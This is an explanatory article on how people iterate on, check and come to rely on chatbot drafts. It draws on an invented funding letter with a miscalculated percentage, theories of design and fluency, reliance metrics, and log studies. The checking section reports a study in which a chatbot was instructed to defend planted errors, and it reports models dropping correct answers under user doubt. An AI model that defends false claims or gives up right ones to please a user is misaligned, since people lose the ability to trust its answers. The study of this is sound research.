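# How users revise and evaluate generative model outputs through multi-turn interaction

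## Drafting, revising and accepting: what happens over several turns

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images, code or other material in response to a request. The most widely used are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and generate a reply one small piece at a time. A user's message and the model's reply together make one *turn*. When later messages build on earlier replies, the exchange is a *multi-turn interaction*. It often ends in an *artifact*, a finished-looking product such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

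Early tests of language models mostly posed isolated prompts and scored the answers. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer exchanges, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests miss ordinary use because people's needs rarely come as single, self-contained questions. This is partly because people find out what they want by looking at the replies they get. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a traveler who starts with general questions about a destination and only later asks for an itinerary. Replies can also create new goals, such as getting the chatbot to define a term it has just used. Building on a reply to improve the work, instead of accepting the first one, is called *iteration and refinement*.

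Researchers study this exchange because iteration gives people control over the result and may help them think. They also study it because a user can steer a text through several versions, like the result, and still send it with a mistake from the first draft.

### One letter, from request to acceptance

In an invented example, the coordinator of a food bank wants $20,000 from a local foundation for a refrigerated van. She asks a model for a one-page letter and pastes in some notes (480 households served in 2024, 600 in 2025, most of the new ones in outlying villages). At this step she decides how much to specify. She sets the length, the amount and the recipient, and leaves the tone and the line of argument to the model.

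The draft arrives in seconds. It has four smooth paragraphs, and the second gives the year's rise in demand as 40%. The correct figure is 25%, since 120 households were added to a base of 480. She has to decide whether to work from this draft or start again with different instructions, and she chooses to keep it.

Then she reads the letter, deciding how closely to read and what to look for, a decision few people notice making. She reads for tone, and sees that the letter is stiff and mentions the villages only near the end. She doesn't catch the 40%, because it is the sort of number such letters contain and it points in the right direction.

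Her follow-up asks for a warmer version with the villages in the opening paragraph. The second version makes both changes but still contains the 40% figure, because she didn't think to mention it.

She makes the last changes herself, editing the draft directly to write a new closing sentence and correct the name of the foundation's director. At this point she has to decide which changes are easier to make by hand than to describe. Researchers call this post-editing, the term that *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) uses for people revising machine-generated drafts.

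Finally she pastes the text onto the food bank's letterhead and mails it. Accepting a draft means deciding to stop revising it, and users usually do this without sending the model another message. A record of the conversation therefore cannot show whether she used the letter, rewrote it or threw it away.

The coordinator turned down the first version, said what she wanted and finished the letter by hand. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) analyzed writing sessions on a large scale and found similar behavior, with people refining and exploring a text and building it jointly with the model. Other users do less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool that ran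 on a language model. Those with the language model tended to take the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. Although the coordinator did revise her letter, it still went out with a false number in it.

### Kinds of follow-up

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) sorts what users asked for in 1,193 public chatbot conversations into 57 types of request. Several of these types matter for drafting. Counting them in logs of real conversations can show how common each one is, but not how it affects the text.

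A user may add a requirement, such as "use bullet points" or "explain like I'm 5," without criticizing the previous response. A correction, by contrast, responds to a problem, which can be either the model's error or an ambiguity in the user's own request. Shelby and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a person clarifies that they meant the book, not the movie.

A user who asks why the model wrote something gets an explanation, but the draft stays the same and the user still has to decide whether to change it. Asking for alternatives produces a new draft. "Try again" rejects a version without identifying what is wrong with it, so Liu and colleagues read such messages as implicit negative feedback. The model gets little information about what to change, but the user gets two versions to compare. Comparing them helps with choosing a tone, but it helps less with finding an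 error that both versions share.

Users edit by hand outside the conversation, so the logs don't record it. The taxonomy's "editing" category instead covers requests for the model to edit ("proofread this essay for clarity"). When a log ends after the second reply, the user may have spent an hour carefully rewriting the text or may have copied it unchanged.

One message can serve several of these purposes at once ("shorter, and are you sure about the 40%?"), so Shelby and colleagues let a message have more than one label. People who build tests for models categorize messages differently. In MT-Eval, a test set that Li and colleagues describe, later turns follow up on a reply, refine a request, expand on a topic or recall something from earlier. These categories describe what the model has to do with the conversation so far, but leave out the user's reason for writing.

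### "Is this what I wanted?" and "Is this true?"

The coordinator asked herself several times whether the letter was what she wanted. She never asked whether it was true.

She is the authority on the first question. If she finds the letter stiff, it is too stiff for her purposes, and no outside evidence could show otherwise. Her opinion doesn't affect the answer to the second, because 600 is 25% more than 480. A text can pass either test and fail the other. In her case the error even helped with the first test, since a 40% rise makes a stronger plea than a 25% rise.

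The two judgements are easy to confuse because users express them in the same way. Shelby and colleagues put "That answer was wrong" and "Your last response was too formal" in a single category, feedback on the system's performance. The grouping is reasonable, since both comments assess a reply and usually prompt a new version. But a user can spend several turns giving such feedback, watch the text improve each time, and feel that they have checked it thoroughly when they have checked its style and not its accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, that users can mistake fluent writing for reliable content.

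The question of truth matters more because leading models still do not always decline to answer questions they cannot answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six domains, including law, health and business. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

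It is easy to misread that as "59% of its answers are wrong." The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't get fully right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions fully right, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and gives partial or missing answers to 16. It could have declined to answer those 24. A model can answer many questions correctly and still have a high rate. Astra, for example, ranked second among all models in the share of questions it got right. The lowest rate on the benchmark's page, 1%, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A rate that low shows that a model seldom guesses, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer correctly.

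The benchmark tests recall of facts, whereas the coordinator's 40% was a mistake with numbers she had supplied, so we shouldn't expect 59% of the claims in a funding letter to be false. In both cases, though, a confident sentence from a leading model is weak evidence that the model had a basis for it.

### Checking inside and outside the conversation

*Checking inside the conversation* means testing an output by questioning the model that produced it. The coordinator could have done this by typing "Where does the 40% come from?" *Checking outside the conversation* means testing the output against something else, such as a source, a calculation, a program run or another person. She could have done this with a calculator.

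Asking the model to check its own answer takes little effort and can work. A model that has to show its arithmetic may redo the sum and arrive at 25%. But the check comes from the same system that made the error. The model may defend the wrong figure with a plausible explanation, perhaps that 40% refers to the villages alone, or it may abandon a right figure because the user sounded doubtful. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists that kind of mistaken backtracking among the traits that make chatbots risky to rely on. Since neither a defense nor a retraction shows whether the figure is right, questions to the model are most useful when they bring out something the user can check elsewhere, such as a sum to work through or a document to open. If the model provides a link, the claim remains unchecked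 until somebody opens the page and finds the sentence that supports it.

Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants three tasks with a chatbot, chosen so that each could be checked in a different way. Participants could check a ranking of survival equipment against their general knowledge, a summary of a 700-word article against the article itself, and a plan for a trip to Copenhagen by searching the web. The researchers had put errors into the chatbot's replies and instructed it to defend them. Participants who questioned the chatbot got a convincing justification, while those who went back to the article could see the mistake. In everyday use, a challenged model may well correct itself, but the user cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model is defending an error.

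### Counting what users accept and reject

To compare users or test whether a remedy works, researchers need to measure reliance. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong model output, measured as the share of wrong items that the user accepts. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct output, measured as the share of correct items that the user rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that both are behaviors, not feelings. For example, a person may distrust a chatbot and still use its figure to meet a deadline.

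Suppose the coordinator now asks for a longer background document containing 20 factual claims, of which 15 are sound and 5 are wrong. She accepts 14 of the sound claims and 3 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 3/5, or 60%, and her under-reliance is 1/15, or about 7%. Overall, she accepts 17 of the 20 claims, or 85%.

That last number says very little by itself. Here she is beside two colleagues who work from the same draft and accept just as much of it:

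| User | Sound claims accepted (of 15) | Wrong claims accepted (of 5) | Overall acceptance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 14 | 3 | 17/20 | 3/5 | 1/15 |
| Colleague A | 15 | 2 | 17/20 | 2/5 | 0/15 |
| Colleague B | 12 | 5 | 17/20 | 5/5 | 3/15 |

Colleague A leaves 2 wrong claims among 17, about 12%. Colleague B removes three good claims and keeps every bad one, so 29% of the remaining claims are wrong, up from 25% in the draft. The acceptance rate does not show that B's review made the document worse.

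The algebra shows why. If *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *O* is over-reliance and *U* is under-reliance, then

overall acceptance = (1 − *p*)(1 − *U*) + *pO*.

For the coordinator, the overall rate is 0.75 × 14/15 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.85. This one number is not enough to calculate the two unknowns, even when *p* is known. The overall rate also becomes less informative about over-reliance as the model improves. If only one claim in 20 is wrong, a user who accepts everything has a rate of 100%, and a user who rejects only the wrong claim has a rate of 95%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly criticizes studies that record only how often people agree with an AI system, because agreement does not show whether the person could tell good advice from bad.

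Some researchers define over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first gives a correct answer, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. This definition isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires an answer given before the advice. Someone who asks for a draft has usually not written one already, and the coordinator never worked out a percentage of her own, so the simpler definition fits drafting better.

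Whichever definition a study uses, its reliance rates depend on the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams answering questions with AI help, reports under-reliance in 3.9% of the occasions when the AI could have helped, and over-reliance in 1.7% of the occasions when the humans were right to begin with. Comparing that 1.7% with the coordinator's 60% would therefore be meaningless.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one item. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. For example, "Demand rose by 40%" can be right about the direction but wrong about the size, so a researcher has to settle in advance how to score it.

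The original funding letter had only one wrong figure, so over-reliance on it could only be 0% or 100%, which is not a useful measurement. In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the errors either. Researchers avoid both problems with *planted errors*, mistakes they add to the model's output so they can count who catches them. Liu and colleagues planted eleven in the article summary and twenty in the travel advice, then scored each participant by the share that remained in the finished work. However, this method gives a participant who cut a passage because it was dull the same credit as one who saw that it was false.

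## Theories of how revision aids thought and why fluent text is believed

Reading a stiff draft led the food bank's coordinator to ask for a warmer letter. She also read the false 40% figure in both versions and believed it. Theories of design and writing help explain why she asked for the change, and theories of how people judge what they read help explain why she believed the figure. Most of these theories are older than language models, and some fit a chatbot's draft better than others.

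### Finding out what one wants by making something

Donald Schön of MIT spent years watching architects, psychiatrists, jazz musicians and other professionals work. He saw that skilled people do most things without being able to say how, and that they start thinking about what they are doing when something surprises them. *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996) discusses this *reflection-in-action*, which Schön describes as thinking about an action while performing it, so that the thought shapes what comes next. For example, a jazz player reflects in action when answering an unexpected phrase without stopping. Schön calls it reflection *on* action when an architect puts down the pencil to think back over the whole project.

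*Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of Schön's 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*, describes at length how a student, Petra, and her teacher, Quist, work on her design for an elementary school on a sloping site. Petra has tried to fit the building to the contours of the land, but it doesn't fit, and she is stuck. Quist lays tracing paper over her sketch and instead imposes the regular geometry of her L-shaped classrooms on the hillside to see what follows. The classrooms now step down the slope on three levels, which can be five feet apart because the ground drops by up to fifteen feet. Five feet is about the height of the tallest child, and the change in level creates sheltered corners that Quist sees as "nooks." A gallery that Petra had treated as a passageway becomes the main feature of the school.

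Schön uses the metaphor of the situation's "back-talk" for a designer's discovery of consequences he did not intend. In a 1992 talk, Schön reduced the cycle to seeing, moving and seeing again. Schön and Wiggins argue in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* that designers construct the meaning of a drawing as they look at it, so seeing takes work too. After each move, Quist asks whether he likes the result, whether it respects his earlier decisions, and what new problems or possibilities it has opened, so his aims change along with the drawing.

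Writers' aims change in a similar way. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) used protocol analysis, in which people report their thoughts aloud as they work. They found that writers pursue goals and that writing can change those goals. Their model has three main processes: planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing the result. They found that one process can interrupt another, and writers move among them in any order, for example planning while they revise.

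Three decades later, *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) removed planning and revision from the model as separate processes. Hayes had come to see revision as the whole writing process on a small scale, in which the reviser detects a problem, plans a solution, puts it into words and writes it down. Revision therefore depends on detecting problems, and which problems revisers detect depends on what they think the task is. College freshmen tend to fix spelling and grammar and overlook poor organization. Hayes and David Wallace gave freshmen eight minutes of instruction in what experienced revisers do, and the quality of their revisions improved dramatically. The coordinator had defined her task narrowly, as getting the tone right, so another five rounds of revision would probably have left the 40% unchanged.

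### The gulfs between a wish and a result

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman divided a person's interaction with a machine into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, working out the actions, performing them, perceiving what the system has done, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of finding actions that will do what the person wants, as when someone can't find the button for bold type. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of telling from the output what has happened, as when someone presses the button and can't see whether anything changed.

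People using a language model don't have to find a button, because typing what they want is the action. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that this narrows the gulf of execution but shifts the difficulty back to the second stage, forming the intention, which interface researchers had mostly taken for granted. They call this new difficulty the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a person's first, vague intention and a request that anticipates what the model can do with it.

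Their example of the gulf of envisioning is a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets a generic toast. The user may not have worked out what the task involves or how the model could help with it (the *capability gap*). She may not know how to word the request, since a small change such as adding "punchy" can greatly alter the output (the *instruction gap*). Or she may have no clear idea of what a good toast for Taylor would contain, and so no standard to judge the result by (the *intentionality gap*). The intentionality gap differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation because the user can understand the output but has no plan of her own to compare it with. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge that calls for both better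 interfaces and models that understand users better.

Subramonyam and colleagues accept that several turns of conversation ought to help, since each reply shows the user a little more of what she wants, but they warn of *fixation*. People become attached to the first solution they see and polish it, missing better ones that would have required a fresh start. The researchers expect this attachment to be strongest in users who start with vague intentions, who are also the people who most need a draft to react to. They advise users to think through the task before prompting.

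Schön also listed "falling in love with an initial design idea" among designers' bad habits. But he thought that designers rarely have the design in their heads in advance, which makes advice to plan first hard to follow. Subramonyam and colleagues, who recommend exploring before committing, cite an early study of artists. The artists who handled and rearranged the objects for a still life produced more original drawings than those who concentrated on execution. This result fits both views, because they explored before committing and, as Schön would have expected, did so by handling their materials.

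### What a model's draft can and cannot do that a sketch does

A draft can surprise its reader, which is the main thing Schön asks of a sketch. The coordinator learned from a stiff letter that she wanted a warm one, and she could have generated five more versions within a minute. A draft can also help someone who discards it. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott, et al., 2023) cites a study in which people writing with a language model found its suggestions helpful even when they did not use them.

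But surprises can be evidence of different things. Schön studied MIT students who used a program called Growltiger, which calculated how a bridge drawn on the screen would bend under a load. Some were astonished to find that a structure could become stiffer when they took material away, and they went back to their equations to find out why. They learned something from the surprise because the program was computing real forces. Quist's sketch has a similar link to the world, since the fifteen feet belong to the actual hillside. The coordinator's draft had no such link to the number of households at her food bank. She could learn from it how a sentence sounded, and through that what she preferred, but a false percentage reads as smoothly as a true one. Code is closer to Growltiger, because a user can run it and see it fail.

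It is also easier to trace an effect to its cause in a sketch than in a prompt, because Quist knows which line he has just moved. A user who changes one phrase in a prompt may find that other parts of the output have changed too, and the same prompt can produce a different reply the next time. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that after a poor reply the user has to work out whether the prompt was unclear, the settings were wrong, the model is weak at the task or the poor result was due to chance.

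A model's first draft looks finished, whereas a pencil sketch is visibly provisional. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, uses the term *interpretive appearance* for the gap between a text's finished form and the traceable work behind it. In Jing's example, every citation in a historical report is genuine, but its central claim about causes repeats another scholar's, and nobody has checked that claim against the primary evidence. Jing is writing about scholarship in the humanities, where traceable work matters more than it does in a one-page letter, but the letter has the same gap because its second paragraph reads as though somebody had done a calculation.

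The largest difference between sketching and revising model output may be that designers draw their own sketches. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) argue in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* that people who write with a model delegate the step between planning and reviewing. If, as Flower and Hayes hold, much of the thinking happens during writing, then these people review a text without having done the thinking that would normally produce it. Yukita and colleagues recommend that tools produce small pieces, which the writer can reorder and correct before asking for full paragraphs. They have outlined such an interface but not tested it. Word processors had side effects too. Studies found that people who moved to them from paper in the 1980s planned less, reread more and remembered less of their own text.

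### Why easy reading feels like truth

*Processing fluency* is the ease a person feels in taking something in, whereas fluency in the ordinary sense is a property of the text. Smooth prose produces this feeling, but so can a fast answer or a familiar statement. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of psychological research in which people used this ease as a cue to truth. One well-known result is the illusion of truth, the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has encountered it before.

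Speed has similar effects. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged an answer more likely to be correct if it appeared sooner after the question. In others, faster online search results made people more confident that they would remember the information, though speed did not appear to affect their memory. A chatbot produces long, smooth text within seconds, so its replies should provide both cues. This is an inference, because the experiments did not use drafts from language models. Tankelevitch and colleagues called for new studies to test whether the effect extends to such drafts.

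Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The coordinator was able to divide 120 by 480, but on this account she didn't because an easy sentence about rising demand gave her no reason to slow down. The distinction alone doesn't explain what makes a reader switch from one kind of thinking to the other. Processing fluency is a possible explanation, since people tend to stop examining what they find easy to process.

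Another explanation of the same mistake is *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the mind to reduce mental work, as people do when they put an appointment in a calendar. Someone who delegates a letter offloads much of the remembering, arranging and reasoning as well as the typing. If the coordinator had written the second paragraph herself, she would have needed a percentage and would probably have worked one out. Instead, she first saw the number when she read the letter. Under this explanation, she never produced the answer that would have exposed the error, whereas under the fluency account she failed to use what she knew. Tankelevitch and colleagues report that people with less confidence in their own abilities offload more, even when researchers control for their actual performance.

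Judging a text one did not write also requires *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user to a manager who delegates work to a team and must then judge the results. The user must assess both the text and how far to trust her own assessment. The second judgement can fail in two separate ways, through poor *calibration* or poor *resolution*. Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches her average accuracy. Resolution is how much more confident she is when she is right than when she is wrong.

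The coordinator's background document has 15 sound claims and 5 wrong ones. A reader who feels 75% sure of every claim is perfectly calibrated, because 75% of the claims are sound. But her confidence has no resolution, so it doesn't help her choose which claims to look up. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might bring an overconfident reader down to 75%, but it wouldn't show her which five claims are wrong.

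Long outputs are harder to evaluate. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman in which people solving reasoning problems settled for answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer, even when they could have answered "I don't know." A reader on the fourth page of a generated report may lower her standards in the same way.

### When polish stopped being expensive

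Another explanation, from economics, concerns what readers could once reasonably infer from good prose. Zhang and colleagues apply to writing the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal is trustworthy when it is too hard to fake.

1. Polished prose used to take education, time or a paid editor.
2. The effort came more easily to people who were competent and careful, so polish was evidence, though imperfect, of competence and care.
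3. Language models produce polish at almost no cost for anyone who asks.
4. Readers go on treating polish as evidence, and so believe well-written errors.

The second step requires polishing to be harder for the writers the reader wants to screen out, not just hard for everyone. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $10 to any writer, and polishing a letter costs a careful writer $4 of effort and a careless one $15. Only the careful writer gains by polishing, so the reader can tell the two apart. If a model cuts the cost to $1 for both, both will polish. Economists call the first case a separating equilibrium and the second a pooling equilibrium.

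Invented figures also illustrate how much less a reader can infer from polish when writers use models. If half of all letters come from careful writers, and 80% of careful writers' letters and 20% of careless writers' letters are polished, a polished letter has an 80% chance of coming from a careful writer. If models raise those shares to 98% and 95%, the chance falls to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95), or about 51%, barely above the 50% chance for any letter.

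The fourth step is the doubtful one, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides evidence against it from one market, coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers hired, and employers stopped relying on it, so their willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

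These employers were in a good position to learn because they paid for the work and saw whether it arrived. A foundation officer who reads a funding letter may never find out that demand rose by 25% rather than 40%. Tailoring is also a cue to a worker's quality, which is different from whether a sentence is true. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on displaying supporting evidence, readers who saw no such display did not detectably distinguish fabricated summaries from accurate ones. They may have trusted the prose, or they may have had nothing else to judge by.

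Text can still carry some information when AI makes it easy to polish. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a mathematical model of applicants and employers in which weaker applicants save the most effort by using AI, so a slightly better letter is no evidence of a stronger applicant. Stronger applicants can still set themselves apart, but they have to write a far more demanding letter or offer evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari cites a study that found employers giving more weight to work histories, which suggests they are moving toward evidence that is harder to fake.

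The costly-signal argument applies better to the foundation officer than to the coordinator, because he doesn't know how much effort went into the polished letter, while she watched the draft appear in seconds. If its polish persuaded her anyway, the cause was either an old habit of treating polish as a sign of effort, which persisted despite what she knew, or the feeling that the text was easy to read.

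Polish is still a useful cue in some circumstances. Zhang and colleagues note that judging by ease can work well where ease goes together with the quality a person cares about. The two go together when the question is whether a letter reads well, and they may do so when the writer had no access to a model, as in a supervised exam. Clumsiness can also still be informative. With the figures above, a clumsy letter has about a 29% chance of coming from a careful writer, compared with 50% for letters in general, but only 3.5% of letters are now clumsy. Within a single generated draft, polish is nearly useless for telling true sentences from false ones, because both are equally smooth.

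### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, and a person who skips a check is not always being careless. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would find the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the user pays *c* and still suffers the loss when there is an error and the check misses it, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is therefore the better choice when

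*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch the error 60% of the time, a missed error would cost $500, and the check takes $10 worth of time.

| *p* | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | *c* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | $500 | $15 | $10 | Check |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | $500 | $6 | $10 | Skip |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | $5,000 | $60 | $10 | Check |

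With $500 at stake, the check pays for itself whenever the chance of error is above about 3.3%. With $5,000 at stake, the threshold drops to about 0.33%. As models improve, users can reasonably skip more checks on minor matters, but a serious matter can still justify checking a claim that is very probably right. Accepting a wrong claim counts as over-reliance, but it isn't proof of bad judgement, because a user who skips a $10 check when the expected loss is only $6 will sometimes let an error through.

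The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of making the user reject a sound claim, and each such mistake costs $100. The benefit in the first row then falls by 0.95 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.75, to $10.25, which barely covers the cost.

Users can also choose between checks. Asking the model "Are you sure?" might cost $1 and catch 10% of errors. Under the first row's conditions, its benefit is $2.50, so it is worth doing, with a net gain of $1.50. The $10 check has a net gain of $5. A user who asks the model and then feels that she has done her checking therefore gains $3.50 less than she would have from the $10 check.

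Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a similar calculation that programming researchers call *attention investment*. A person weighs the attention that automating a task would save against the attention it would take to set up. Both calculations are difficult because the person has to guess the numbers. Smooth prose may change the reader's estimate of *p* without changing *p* itself. If the true chance of error is 5% and the text makes it feel like 2%, she will skip a check that was worth making. Offloading may also lower *d*, at least when checking consists of rereading, because a reader with no figure of her own has less to compare the text with. And a user who never checks gets little evidence about how often the model is wrong, so an occasional check is worth more than the formula implies.

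### Where the theories lead to different predictions

If the accounts of drafting by Schön and by Flower and Hayes are right, users should end a conversation with aims they did not have at the start, and the text should suit them better. If people mistake ease of reading for truth, users should also become more confident in the facts, even when no turn dealt with them. Both effects can occur with the same text, so researchers cannot separate them by measuring only whether users are more satisfied after five turns. They need to measure fit, accuracy and confidence separately.

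Researchers could test Schön's account against that of Subramonyam and colleagues by varying when people first see a draft. If fixation is the main danger, people who write down what they want before seeing any output should consider a wider range of versions and judge them better. If people discover their aims by making things, an early rough version should lead them to aims that the written plan missed.

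To separate the effects of fluency and offloading, an experimenter could give one group false claims in smooth prose and another group the same claims in awkward prose. If ease of reading misleads people, readers of the awkward version should catch more errors. If people miss errors because they left the thinking to the model, style should matter little, and readers who first work out their own answer should catch more errors in either version.

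If the costly-signal argument is right, people who regularly find out which polished texts were wrong should learn to stop trusting polish, as the employers on Freelancer.com stopped paying for tailored proposals. The influence of a feeling of ease should be harder to unlearn, and should affect even readers who know that a machine wrote the text in seconds.

Higher stakes provide another test, since the formula implies that people should check more as the loss *L* grows. But a reader who finds nothing odd in a sentence may put the chance of error at one in a thousand, and then even a $5,000 loss justifies only $3 worth of checking. A question mark beside the 40% should help her more than a reminder of how much is at stake.

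## What logs of real conversations show

Chatbot companies can log what people type, so researchers can count how often users question a claim like the coordinator's 40%. The logs come from people doing their own work rather than a task set by an experimenter, and one study can cover thousands of conversations.

### Anthropic's AI Fluency Index

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations from January 20–26, 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for its chatbot Claude. "AI fluency" is Anthropic's term for a user's skill in working with AI.

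The index builds on a list of 24 behaviors that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic to describe safe and effective use of AI. Only 11 of the 24 are visible in a conversation. The other 13 happen elsewhere; one example is being honest with colleagues about AI's part in a piece of work. Anthropic ran a separate classifier for each of the 11, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to mark the behavior as present or absent in each conversation. A user who checks one fact out of twenty therefore counts the same as a user who checks all twenty.

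The table gives the percentage of conversations in which users showed seven of the behaviors. "Iteration" is short for iteration and refinement.

| Behavior | All | With iteration | Without iteration | With artifacts | Without artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 85.7 | – | – | 94.1 | 84.5 |
| Clarifies the goal | 51.1 | 54.5 | 30.9 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Gives examples of good output | 41.1 | 44.4 | 21.8 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
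| Specifies the format | 30.0 | 32.4 | 16.1 | 42.8 | 28.3 |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| Questions the reasoning | 15.8 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Checks facts | 8.7 | not given | not given | 5.5 | 9.2 |

The other four behaviors were telling Claude how to interact with the user (30%), describing the tone (22.7%), defining the audience (17.6%) and asking Claude about the approach before starting (10.1%). Checking facts was the least common of the eleven behaviors.

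The 85.7% covers only conversations with several exchanges, and Anthropic also screened out greetings, test messages and small talk, so it doesn't measure how common iteration is across all chatbot use. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message. If the same were true of Claude.ai, at most about 32% of its conversations (0.857 × 0.37) would involve iteration. This is only an illustration, because the WildChat sample dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from a different service.

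Anthropic tested the reliability of its rates by comparing days and languages. The iteration rate ranged from 81.4% on Saturday to 87.9% on the weekday when it was highest, and most behaviors varied by 3 points or less across six languages. These comparisons show that the classifiers behaved consistently, but a consistent classifier can still repeat the same mistakes. Even a small error rate can distort the figure for a rare behavior. If the fact-checking classifier wrongly flagged 3% of the conversations without a fact check, those errors would account for almost a third of the measured 8.7% fact-checking rate.

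### Why iteration and questioning occur together

Users questioned Claude's reasoning in fewer than one in five conversations with iteration, but that was 5.6 times the rate in conversations without it. They were also 4 times as likely to spot missing context when they iterated. Conversations with iteration contained 2.67 other behaviors on average, compared with 1.33 in those without. Anthropic's advice to treat the first reply as a starting point is sensible, but these ratios don't show that iterating makes people more critical.

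Iteration and questioning may be associated partly because their definitions overlap. A message such as "Are you sure about the 40%?" can count as both.

Longer conversations also give every behavior more chances to appear. Suppose users question the reasoning in 1.6% of their messages, whatever kind of conversation they are having. The chance of at least one such message among *n* is

1 − (1 − 0.016)<sup>*n*</sup>.

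This gives 3.2% for two messages and about 18% for twelve, close to the two rates Anthropic found. If conversations with iteration were six times as long as the others, length could explain the entire difference. Anthropic doesn't report the lengths or adjust for them. *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, also from Anthropic, raises another possibility, that complex tasks call for both more iteration and more of the other behaviors.

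Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, did adjust for length and complexity, using different logs. They sampled 1,000 English WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each user's AI fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high. They modeled their method on Anthropic's and found a similar pattern. Claude classified 93% of the conversations in the high group as collaborative, with the user refining goals and assessing replies, but under 1% of those in the minimal group.

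Potts and Sudhof also found more failures among users with high AI fluency. Other language models flagged a failure in 64% of these users' conversations, compared with 24% for users with minimal fluency. Potts and Sudhof attribute the difference partly to the harder tasks that fluent users attempt. Users with minimal fluency gave no sign that there was a problem in 86% of failures, compared with 22% for users with high fluency.

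Higher AI fluency was associated with both more success and more visible failures, even in a statistical model that held the number of turns and task complexity constant, so these two factors don't fully explain the association in these logs. But the result on visibility is partly circular, because pushing back both raises a user's fluency rating and makes a failure visible. "Success" meant that the models detected no sign of failure in the text, and nobody asked the users whether they got what they needed. Longer conversations succeeded less often, other things being equal, but this doesn't mean that extra turns do harm, since people have more reason to keep typing when the replies are bad.

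Potts and Sudhof also found that a few unusual sources can easily distort a log. Of their 26,958 conversations, 4,335 used versions of one prompt for the image generator Midjourney that had gone viral in 2023. The classifier rated 98% of these users as moderately AI-fluent, although they had mostly pasted in someone else's instructions. Another 1,654 conversations seem to have come from a bot in an online game's group chat. The researchers excluded both sets, 22% of the sample, from their main analysis.

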